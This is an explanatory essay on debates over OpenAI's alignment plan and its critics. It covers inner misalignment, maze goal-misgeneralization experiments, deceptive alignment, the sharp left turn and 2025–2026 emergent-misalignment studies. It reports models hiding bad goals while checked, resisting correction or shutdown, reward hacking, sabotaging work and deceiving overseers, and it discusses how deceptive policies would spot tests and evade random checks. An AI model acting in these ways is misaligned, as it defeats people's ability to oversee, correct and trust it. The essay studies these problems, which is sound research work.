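In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated the difficulty of alignment, and they later published the discussion. One reader of Leike's essay doubted that anyone near MIRI held the view he described, and thought they only considered it important to understand consequentialist reasoning. Another replied that the view was a major point of dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky. As that reader understood Yudkowsky, any AI that could devise a good plan for building aligned AGI would have to be good at consequentialist reasoning. The first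 reader accepted the correction.

A chess program plans very well, but only about the board, so planning ability alone does not establish the objection. Yudkowsky's side also has to show that developers can't confine alignment research in a similar way, and Leike's main counterexample was about this step.

Leike imagined an AI that proves theorems. Researchers would give it a formal mathematical statement, and it would return a proof or a counterexample. A proof checker, a simple program, would then check every step, so researchers would accept only proofs that follow from the axioms, whatever the AI's goals. He thought this would speed up any alignment research that relies on formal mathematics, and could help people verify computer programs and find security flaws.

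In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked whether such a prover would count as a consequentialist if developers trained it like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. It would learn by planning, but it "doesn't care about anything that happens after the current theorem is proved". The commenter thought a lot would depend on where developers set the boundaries of each training episode. If that's right, a system can plan very well without pursuing any goal beyond its current task, and keeping tasks short, as Leike prefers, reduces the danger more than making the system less intelligent.

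The theorem prover is a good counterexample to the claim that useful systems are always dangerous, but theorem proving is only a small part of the research Leike wanted to automate. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that the theorem captures anything important about a real AI system. Leike had written in September that nobody had a formal theory of alignment, and most of his team's work was experimental.

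It seemed clear to him that a much weaker system could help with that kind of work, and he expected to show this with "relatively mundane AI systems". He thought it pretty hopeless to model the thoughts of systems much smarter than people, and preferred to reason from the rewards developers give them. He acknowledged that this approach leaves out goals a system learns for itself.

### Using one AI to control another

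John Wentworth objected to the strategy without claiming to know which step would fail. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), he compared using one AI to oversee or help design another to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. He argued that the mayor of Tokyo should refuse even if the mayor can't find a hole in the researchers' elaborate safety plan.

He thought such plans were brittle because something unexpected always happens and people can't recover when it does. People need AI assistance because they can't notice the relevant problems on their own, so they won't notice when the assistant misses one. If they use a possibly misaligned system to build another, they have no better way to detect misalignment in the new system, since they would already have used any better method on the old one.

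Wentworth took the comparison from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, who had mocked the idea of using software to correct hardware errors. Several commenters replied that engineers do this all the time. Storage systems keep redundant data so that software can reconstruct data lost from a failing disk. Other commenters answered that engineers have a well-tested theory of such errors and can usually assume that failures are mostly independent.

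If three reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of flaws get past all three. If they all miss the same flaws, 10% still get through. In recursive reward modeling (RRM), the assistant and the system it helps people judge may be copies of the same model, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

Another commenter thought Wentworth's story should have started earlier, with an ordinary Tokyo policeman who would help create a slightly more powerful policeman, and so on. If one of them couldn't see how to control the next, he could say so and the process would stop. A sceptic answered that a hundred such steps would add a hundred chances for something to go wrong. Leike and colleagues had left this concern about accumulating errors open in 2018.

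Wentworth's argument is strongest for work that people can't check at all, which Leike intended to discard. It is weaker against an early assistant whose mistakes people can still catch. People still have to know which kind of work they are looking at.

### Assisting research and doing it

Another commenter on the December essay accepted that a harmless AI could assist alignment research, but not that it could do the research. The commenter noted that Google Docs also helps alignment researchers without being dangerous. The commenter would welcome a tool that made researchers 20% more productive, but wouldn't call it an approach to alignment. Such a tool wouldn't end the shortage of researchers or let a company turn computing power into alignment progress, which would require that doubling the number of computers almost double the amount of research. The commenter expected AI that could do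 this to arrive too close to the most dangerous stage to be of much use in planning.

A simple formula shows how much separates a useful tool from Leike's ambition. Suppose AI does a share p of the work at no cost in time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Their output is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − p)

AI needs to do only about 17% of the work to raise output by 20%. Doing half the work doubles output, doing 90% raises it tenfold, and doing 99% raises it a hundredfold. Leike told AXRP in 2023 that 99% or 99.9% of tasks would have to be automated to get a lot of work out of the system. At that level, the few tasks left to people determine the project's speed, so a restriction that leaves them a small but time-consuming task can remove most of the gain.

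Wentworth made a similar point in a conversation with Eli, who summarised it in *Utilizing AI for alignment*. Eli thought it fairly likely that "non-scary" AI could contribute at least half of the productivity in alignment research. Wentworth replied that doubling productivity almost certainly wouldn't decide the outcome, because people would either solve alignment or miss by a factor of more than ten. He was speaking off the cuff and gave no evidence for that factor. Eli agreed but was more hopeful that AI could take over more than 90% of the work, though he put the chance below 50%.

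One reply to the commenter on Leike's essay restated the disagreement as being about how much consequentialist reasoning it takes to do 95% or 99% of alignment work. Leike's examples don't settle this. The theorem prover is safe because its task is limited, while an AI that chose research projects and interpreted surprising results would need much broader judgment. Leike wrote that choosing better projects could greatly speed up alignment research, but that it was probably the task he would least like to entrust to models that might not be aligned.

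### Which comes first, help or danger?

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He expected AI to become useful gradually, generating ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought a system that could double that pace could probably also greatly speed up alignment research. He also doubted that a capable system could hide its abilities while waiting to act, because developers keep training systems to do impressive things and so select against those that hold back.

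He didn't think this made the problem go away. He asked why anyone should expect AI to solve alignment if people can't, and he agreed with Yudkowsky that there might not be much time between weak systems and very strong ones. He thought AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to most of it within a few years.

Leike's plan therefore depended on more than useful AI arriving before dangerous AI. A commenter on his March essay listed three other conditions. Developers had to be able to train the assistant with RRM, or something like it, well enough to get useful research from it. They had to build it before anyone built a system that takes more alignment progress to make safe. And the assistant had to be available for long enough, or speed up research enough, to produce at least about as much alignment progress as people had made until then. Another commenter, who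 found Yudkowsky's pessimism unconvincing, still gave roughly even odds that AI would become better than people at advancing AI before it made progress on alignment.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that planning becomes dangerous at a level of ability below the one needed for most alignment research. The useful abilities must also be hard to separate from the dangerous ones, because otherwise developers could collect ideas, proofs and criticisms from systems that never pursue goals beyond a single task. Leike's restrictions only have to work for a while, so Yudkowsky's argument requires them to fail before the assistant has contributed much.

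MIRI returned to the objection in *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), which argues that an AI capable of hard tasks must be approximately consequentialist. The report covers AI that can do hard, novel science, including alignment research. Its summary, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, names OpenAI's Superalignment team as the most prominent group the argument applies to.

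A commenter on the summary's LessWrong copy argued that an AI that can build a fusion rocket would generally be dangerous, but that one that can only design a rocket from general principles probably wouldn't be. Someone replied that the danger may indeed come from AI that tries to bring about effects in the real world, but that even a system whose only goal was to run certain computations might act in the world to get more computing power. The difficulty, according to the reply, was keeping the system's goals within its task. Leike would have to solve the same problem for an assistant that designs experiments.

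Yudkowsky and Soares took up the question again in Chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter discusses whether people can "just direct AI to solve the problem", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises a concern that doesn't depend on how well an AI plans. Plans like Leike's require developers to stop for a while at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more capable than people, and they may find that hard even if progress is gradual.

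Leike later told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't "really superhuman yet".

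## How hard did the team expect it to be to align learned goals?

Leike's restrictions on the research assistant matter most if the assistant has learned a goal that its developers never intended. He had discussed this possibility in May 2022 in *What is inner alignment?*, which restated a rather philosophical worry in machine learning terms. He thought developers could use "simple techniques" to turn the problem into one his team had to solve anyway, that of reliably judging a system's work.

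### Learning how to learn

Leike started from meta-reinforcement learning, in which developers train a policy, which chooses a system's next action from what the system observes, to be good at learning new tasks. Each new task is an inner problem, such as finding the way through an unfamiliar maze. The policy keeps its memory across several attempts at the maze, so it can explore at first and use what it found later. The outer problem is to get better at this kind of learning in general. One outer episode covers all the attempts at one maze, after which the training algorithm uses the rewards to improve the policy and gives it another maze.

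After enough mazes, the policy contains a learning algorithm. It gets better at a new maze by using its memory, without changes to its parameters. Leike called such an algorithm a learned optimiser, to distinguish it from the optimiser that developers use to train the model. He thought language models already had one, which they use when given an optimisation problem and asked to reason step by step.

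He then removed the rewards that the policy normally sees while it works, so that in this "rewardless" version it gets only observations from each task. During training, the developers still have a reward function. At the end of each outer episode, they add up the rewards, usually giving later ones less weight, and train on the total. After training, there are no rewards. The policy can do well only if it has learned to tell from its observations which outcomes the developers would have rewarded, so it has to contain some version of their reward function. In a neural network, that version is usually implicit, and developers may not be able to find or read it.

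Leike defined a policy as inner misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired reward function on the inner problem at test time.

The definition doesn't require the policy to be deceptive. It compares two reward functions on the situations the policy encounters after training. A policy can therefore match its developers' wishes on one day's tasks but not the next day's, even if its parameters haven't changed.

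Leike's toy example was a row of slot machines, which researchers call a multi-armed bandit. Pulling a lever returns a list of numbers, o, instead of a payout. The reward is r = f(o), where f is a fixed function that the policy never sees, so the policy has to approximate f to know which levers are good. If the numbers at test time fall outside the range seen in training, the approximation may be badly wrong, in which case the policy will systematically pull the wrong levers.

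### A worked example

Suppose objects in a maze have two features, "yellow" and "gem", which each count as 1 if present and 0 if not. The developers want the policy to collect gems. In training, every gem is yellow and nothing else is. The policy ends up scoring objects like this:

score = 0.8 × yellow + 0.2 × gem

| Object | Where the policy meets it | Desired reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
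| Yellow gem | Training | 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Yellow star | Test | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red gem | Test | 1 | 0.2 |

The score is exactly right on every object in training, so the training algorithm has no error to correct. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 1 would fit just as well. When the policy has to choose between a yellow star and a red gem at test time, it navigates to the star as skilfully as it did in training.

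A policy with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would have gone to the gem. More mazes of the same kind wouldn't have shown the developers which of the two policies they had.

### What happened in real mazes

Leike took this case from an experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, to reach a yellow gem placed anywhere in a maze. They then had it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

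Leike called this the best empirical example of inner alignment problems he had seen. He admitted that it was in a way unreasonable to expect the policy to know which way to generalise. He was concerned that an agent can fail to generalise and still be very good at achieving its goals.

Koch and colleagues produced the same effect in other ways. In the game CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, which requires keys, and trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes got distracted by the keys displayed in its inventory.

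The experiments fit Leike's definition only loosely. Koch and colleagues said they weren't focusing on learned optimisers, and in a later version of the paper they wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". The agent also couldn't learn a new maze in the way meta-reinforcement learning describes, because its network had no recurrent elements and so no memory. The maze experiments show that a policy can keep its skills and pursue the wrong thing, but they don't show whether a policy that learns as it goes would do the same.

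It isn't even clear that such an agent has a single learned reward function. In the later version, Koch and colleagues let the CoinRun agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no real difference. Yet the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the agent had learned to go right even though its critic had learned to value the wall.

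The preference for colour turned out to be partly luck. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) starts from a version of the experiment in which the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. Given that choice, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed.

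Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to how the agents receive images, which is as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and which one it relies on is arbitrary. A regression across agents supported this explanation but left much of the variation unexplained (R² of 0.56). In a separate run of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

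In the worked example, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore aren't a property of the training method. If the developers retrain the policy from a different seed, they may get 0.4 and 0.6, and what they learned by testing the first policy may not apply to the second.

### From mazes to language models

Leike expected inner misalignment to be most surprising where developers don't think of a task as reinforcement learning, because they won't be looking for a learned reward function. His main case was few-shot prompting, in which a user gives a language model several worked examples and then a new question of the same kind. The model has to infer the goal from the examples, much as a policy infers it from its first attempts at a maze. A model trained with reinforcement learning to do this better may misread the goal of an unfamiliar prompt and then plan its answer around the wrong goal.

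His second example was a model that learns to play new board games from written rules. People then invent a game and describe it in a way the model hasn't encountered, perhaps in another language. The model misunderstands how to win, so it can lose even if it plans very well.

Both cases were hypothetical. Leike didn't think any of the failures he described would surprise people who had worked on meta-reinforcement learning. He said the most important milestone for inner alignment research would be demonstrating failures that did surprise machine learning practitioners.

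### Turning it into a problem the team already had

The remedy Leike proposed was to keep training. If developers have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can see the policy doing badly and retrain it there. He listed what this would take:

- **Reliable evaluation.** Developers need a way to judge what the policy is doing at test time, so that they can give it a training signal.
- **Detection of distribution shift.** They need to notice when the tasks have changed, so that they know whether they can still trust the policy and the reward function.
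- **Safe exploration.** Where mistakes are costly, the policy has to avoid unsafe situations among the new tasks before developers have had a chance to retrain it.

Leike regarded these as things developers needed anyway for outer alignment, and in that sense he reduced one problem to another.

In the worked example, people notice that the maze now contains yellow things that aren't gems. They check the policy's choices and give a reward of 1 for a red gem and 0 for a yellow star. The policy had overrated the star and underrated the red gem by 0.8 each. If each round of retraining halves both errors, the first round lowers the weight on yellow from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the weight on gems from 0.2 to 0.6, so the policy switches to the red gem. After a second round the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A yellow gem scores 1 throughout, so the policy performs just as well on the old mazes.

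Koch and colleagues had some evidence that points the same way. They trained more CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and agents that had seen more variety ignored the coin less often at test time. But these agents saw the variety during their original training, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent that had already learned to run right could be corrected.

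The example also assumes that the judge can tell a gem from a star. In RLHF, the judge is usually a reward model, which can make the same mistake as the policy. If it has only seen yellow gems, it may also have learned weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It would then give the yellow star a high score, and retraining against it would not change the policy. Leike answered that developers must update the reward model on the new tasks quickly enough. He pointed to the Atari agents that had learned to exploit a frozen reward model.

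### When the policy causes the shift

Leike noted that a policy can change its own circumstances, in addition to facing changes in the outside world that developers might hope to prepare for. Reward depends on the situations an agent ends up in, so training encourages it to bring about situations that yield high reward. Researchers call the resulting change auto-induced distributional shift. The usual example is a recommender system that raises engagement by filling a platform with the kind of people who were already more engaged.

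Leike applied this to his board-game player. Suppose it uses toxic language and drives some users away. If the people who stay or replace them like different games, and the policy misunderstands how to win those games, it has caused its own inner misalignment.

Retraining therefore has to keep up with the change in users. If the policy loses a tenth of its original users every week and developers update the reward model every ten weeks, about 65% of the original users will have gone by the first update. If developers update it every week, 90% of the users will be the same as at the previous update. Leike accepted that the shift might outpace the updates, but he didn't estimate how fast updates would need to be, which surely depends on the system.

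### How much difficulty the texts assume

Leike wrote in May 2022 that he thought "we can address the inner alignment problem described here using simple techniques". In December, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he repeated the argument almost word for word but called it only "plausible" that simple techniques would work. He said his team had "yet to see a convincing demonstration" of inner misalignment emerging in its language models, though he acknowledged that others had shown learned goals generalising badly. Because language models can learn from examples in a prompt, he also found it plausible that they would one day carry out reinforcement learning within a prompt.

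The team expected a real problem that ordinary methods could probably handle. Neither of Leike's essays reported an experiment that tested the whole remedy. The absence of a convincing case in 2022 was also fairly weak evidence, since models did little long-term planning and there were few ways to detect a learned goal. Later sections cover the experiments researchers have run since.

Leike, Schulman and Wu were more guarded in OpenAI's August post, where they allowed that the hardest parts of alignment might lie outside the training signal. Inner misalignment is an obvious candidate, although they didn't name it. If it is one of those parts, Leike's reduction fails, because he wanted to reduce inner misalignment to the problem of getting a good training signal.

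In the December essay, Leike replied to a concern about latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report things it knows and people can't check. He closed that reply by writing that, on the evidence so far, "the most difficult obstacles to alignment will be encountered elsewhere", meaning that he didn't expect this problem to be the hardest. The sentence isn't evidence that he thought inner alignment was easy, because his discussion of learned goals comes later and contains no such comparison.

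### What if the policy behaves well while people check?

Leike's remedy requires the policy to make a visible mistake, and it works well in the maze. Koch and colleagues pointed out that an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on the original reward, so measuring that reward after the shift will reveal the problem.

A deceptively aligned model would not show that sign. A policy might want yellow things but also have worked out that people are checking it and will change its weights if it goes to the star. It would then go to the red gem whenever it thinks someone is watching. Leike's remedy relies only on the policy's behavior, so even with a perfect reward function the error would be zero and there would be nothing to retrain on. By his definition the policy would still be misaligned, because the reward function inside it is the wrong one.

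Richard Ngo, a colleague at OpenAI whom Leike had thanked for feedback on the May essay, described in detail how this danger might arise in training. His paper, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), came out in the same month as the August post. In his account, early policies will learn a mixture of good and bad goals, and people will gradually notice and penalise the bad behaviour. Later policies will understand that they are AI systems in training and know what their supervisors want to see. A policy with a bad long-term goal will then have its own reasons to earn high reward, because people are more likely to deploy it if it seems trustworthy, and training is less likely to change its goal if it scores well.

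Ngo thought training might even favour such policies. Wherever the reward function contains an error, a policy that aims for high reward will get some reward that an honest policy passes up. This advantage shrinks as the reward function improves, which supports Leike's emphasis on evaluation. But Ngo also saw that progress would become hard to judge, because if people observe less deception as training goes on, the policy may have become either more obedient or more careful not to get caught.

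Developers could try to catch a deceptive policy by creating situations in which it thinks it can misbehave unseen. Ngo expected such a policy to look out for these tests, and he thought recognising an artificial situation was typically much easier than creating a convincing one.

When Leike's December essay appeared on LessWrong as *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, someone asked him how, if at all, the approach dealt with deceptive alignment. No one in the thread replied to the question.

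### Judging behaviour and judging motives

Another commenter in the thread came closer to getting an answer. The commenter agreed that behaviour is mostly easier to judge than to produce, but argued that a system's underlying motives are harder to judge, and that judging them would probably take better interpretability tools than anyone had. If the motives are bad, the system may choose its behaviour to manipulate the person judging it, which makes the behaviour much harder to judge too. The commenter added that the team's daily incentives might push it towards such systems, since systems that plan well would do better research, and that the team wouldn't necessarily notice.

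Leike replied that he agreed about behaviour and that motives mattered. He thought it was important whether one pictured the motives as coming from the reward model or from "some opaque inner optimizers". Developers can test a reward model extensively, including with inputs designed to break it, and can hope to interpret it to some degree. He was "pretty bullish" about evaluating both the reward model and the behaviour.

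That answer works well for a policy whose goal is roughly what the reward model rewards. It helps little with a policy whose goal came from somewhere else, which is the case that worried the commenter. In the worked example, testing the reward model would correctly show that it gives gems higher scores, but this wouldn't help because the problem is in the policy.

A few days later, in *Reframing inner alignment*, the researcher davidad (2022) defended a much more demanding version of something like Leike's reduction. He wanted a scoring function that rates a policy on everything it might do, including in rare situations that never occur in training. A harmful deceptive policy must do something harmful in some situation, so a function that covers every situation will give it a lower score without anyone having to look for deception itself.

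Alex Turner, who also writes on alignment, answered that there are almost certainly policies that do harm but still score well by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring function. davidad agreed that this was true of most scoring functions but classed it as a failure of outer alignment. Erik Jenner, another commenter, noted that the function has to contain a model of the world. If an AI can detect a difference between that model and the real world, a policy can score perfectly in the model and still cause a disaster in reality. davidad agreed that this would be a weakness, but he expected modeling reality accurately to be easier than specifying what people value.

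The exchange shows how much the reduction depends on the reward function. One can always describe a hidden bad goal as a failure to evaluate the policy in the right situation, but the evaluator then has to cover situations that people haven't thought of. Even davidad expected his scoring function to be extremely hard to compute, and Leike was hoping for something far weaker, a reward model that people could build and update with feedback.

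Interpretability might make up for the limits of behavioural evaluation, and both Leike and his critics hoped for progress on it. davidad warned against relying on a detector that searches a network for signs of misalignment, because training could produce a policy that behaves the same way but hides those signs. Jenner thought an imperfect detector could still be useful, since it might only have to discourage the simplest deceptive policies enough for training to settle on an honest one.

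Turner had a more basic complaint, that the division into inner and outer alignment was a mistake. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the strategy he opposed, in which developers capture what they want in a training objective, train on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner's essay of the same name calls the last step unnecessary, "anti-natural", and possibly harder than the whole alignment problem. Leike's definition is open to this complaint, since it calls a policy misaligned whenever its learned reward function differs from the desired one. Leike's remedy is less open to it, because he would have been satisfied with a policy that behaves well on every kind of task, as long as people keep checking.

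### Failures that nobody gets to correct

Retraining happens after a mistake, so it can correct an agent that walks to the wrong object in a maze but doesn't help when an action can't be undone. Leike therefore required safe exploration. This is a strange requirement for a misaligned policy, which would have to avoid dangerous situations in a new environment before anyone could trust its judgment there. Leike didn't explain how developers would achieve this, noting only that they had to solve the problem in any case.

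*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that a system that passes every test in development may not stay safe once it can act in the world. Many failures caused by misgeneralised goals, including deception, might become visible only after a system has dangerous capabilities. davidad added that a policy needn't be deceptive to be dangerous in this way, because an incompetent one can also do fatal damage.

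A sufficiently capable system might also resist correction. Ngo considered an AI that had learned to pursue a broadly good goal, such as human wellbeing, but not to obey people. It would have no reason to let people correct what they saw as mistakes in that goal. Developers would have to get the goal right before the system became able to stop them from changing it.

Leike came closest to replying in his essays when he answered people who worried that nobody knows how well models will generalise. He agreed with them but thought they didn't go far enough. He argued that developers should try hard not to rely on generalisation at all, because if they stop evaluating what their systems do, they are "flying blind" and may not notice a problem until it is far too late. He wanted to drop the distinction between training and deployment, so that a highly capable system would always have some chance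 of being supervised. He made an exception for reward models, as long as developers pick the cases people label at random from the same tasks.

If people examine a random 1% of a system's actions, they have about a 99.3% chance of catching a system that misbehaves 500 times. If it misbehaves only once, they have a 1% chance of examining that action, and by then it has happened. The prospect of a check might still deter the system, but only if it can't tell which actions people will examine. This deterrence is probably the best argument for Leike's proposal as a defence against deception.

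### Do abilities generalise further than alignment?

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a reason to expect the mistakes to come all at once. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that some AI will eventually generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He called this the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the AI's alignment wouldn't generalise along with its abilities.

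His analogy was human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which worked well for a long time. When people became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they kept their taste for good food and invented condoms rather than start pursuing genetic fitness itself.

Soares also proposed a mechanism, in which many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans, because these lessons, like arithmetic, have a simple logical structure. An AI that learns some of them will therefore tend to learn the rest. He argued that nothing comparable pushes its goals towards what people want, and that an AI that plans well has a reason to avoid shutdown, so its new planning skill counteracts training to accept shutdown.

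He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities leap ahead and all of this training stops working.

Soares expected success of that kind before the turn, so he didn't find it reassuring. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that alignment is easy and that Soares is right, and that the probability of well-behaved early models is 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. Seeing well-behaved models should then raise your confidence that alignment is easy from 50% to only about 53%. Leike's favourable evidence from InstructGPT is much stronger if you think early models would probably have been hard to train under Soares's view.

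Soares admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, because he expected little further warning. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he couldn't specify those levels in advance. He also said he was summarising his view, not fully arguing for it.

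The analogy with evolution is weaker against Leike's plan than it first appears, because the plan consists largely of supervision that can catch a problem and promptly retrain the model. Natural selection had no such supervision when people began using condoms. Soares conceded that human developers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than evolution had. His argument therefore depends on the AI quickly becoming impossible to correct, either because its abilities jump between one check and the next or because it hides the change.

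Leike didn't respond to Soares by name in either essay. He agreed that good generalisation in the past didn't guarantee it in future, and his answer was to keep evaluating. Whether that is enough probably depends on how much AI systems do on their own. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, also covers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. The reviewer attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

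Leike also never explained what his team would conclude if its systems stopped making visible mistakes after several rounds of retraining. On his account, that would mean the method had worked, but on Ngo's, the systems might have learned which mistakes people look for.

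## Has retraining on trusted feedback been enough to correct learned goals?

Leike's milestone in *What is inner alignment?* was a failure that would surprise machine learning practitioners. In 2025, researchers produced a good candidate for such a failure, which also gave them badly behaved language models on which to try his remedy of retraining.

### A failure that researchers didn't expect

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

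Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this. His team ran a small survey before revealing the result, and the respondents hadn't expected it. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers at Imperial College London then got higher rates of misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

This result meets Leike's test for surprise, but it fits his definition of inner misalignment less neatly. He had in mind a policy that learns the wrong goal from a sound training signal, whereas Betley and colleagues deliberately trained on bad answers. The surprise was how broadly the model generalized from them. In the maze experiments, "go to yellow things" and "go to gems" both explained the training rewards. Similarly, "write insecure code" and "be a malicious character" both explain the training examples here, and the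 model learned something close to the second.

OpenAI researchers found evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad training, then artificially raised and lowered each one. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones likely to give it.

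They also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. They took this result as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, reports fine-tuning models on harmless data about aesthetic or scatological preferences. An AI judge classed 54 of 918 coherent answers to the usual eight questions (5.9%) as misaligned after training on the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the scatological data. Other researchers had reported 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from malicious data.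 This objection doesn't explain the strongest cases. Wang and colleagues cite models with as few as 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent.

### Retraining with 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then tried something very close to Leike's remedy. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. Within 35 training steps, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that 30 steps were enough, using 120 examples, or 2% of the number that had caused the problem. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left a rate of 0.5% after 35 steps.

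Later OpenAI work suggests why so little training was enough. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that bad training also weakens some of the original model's features, and that strengthening them again can re-align it. If the helpful character is still there, retraining only has to bring it back, which should be much easier than teaching good behaviour from scratch.

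The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues claimed only that light fine-tuning fixes "this specific type of emergent misalignment". They also knew what had gone wrong, could easily provoke it, and had plenty of correct answers to train on, which are advantages that developers may lack.

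### What the retraining missed

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the sequence with a harder test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked each model the standard eight questions 100 times each, then asked them again with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure code data.

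After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the instruction.

At a rate of 0.41%, a test of 800 answers would contain about three bad ones, and testers would see them only if they thought of the right cue. At the same rate, a million real requests would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers, though this is probably an overestimate because Betley's team chose the questions to bring out bad behaviour. The retraining worked well for most purposes, but least well in the setting where the model had learned to misbehave.

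Mixing good and bad data in one round of training was much worse than retraining afterwards. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20% of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Developers who tested this model in the usual way would have seen nothing to correct.

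### When the bad lesson comes from ordinary training

In all these experiments, researchers had chosen the bad behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how a model might learn bad behaviour from a developer's own training tasks. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass when the program doesn't work. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues took a pretrained model and either described a few such tricks in its instructions or trained it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its own models and on which the tricks could work.

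The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage work and behave deceptively towards its overseers, although nobody had rewarded it for any of that. This result is closer to what worried Leike than Betley's experiment was, because the developers wanted working programs but their reward was flawed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, RLHF on chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable all worked better. The last method, called inoculation prompting, is based on the idea that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat.

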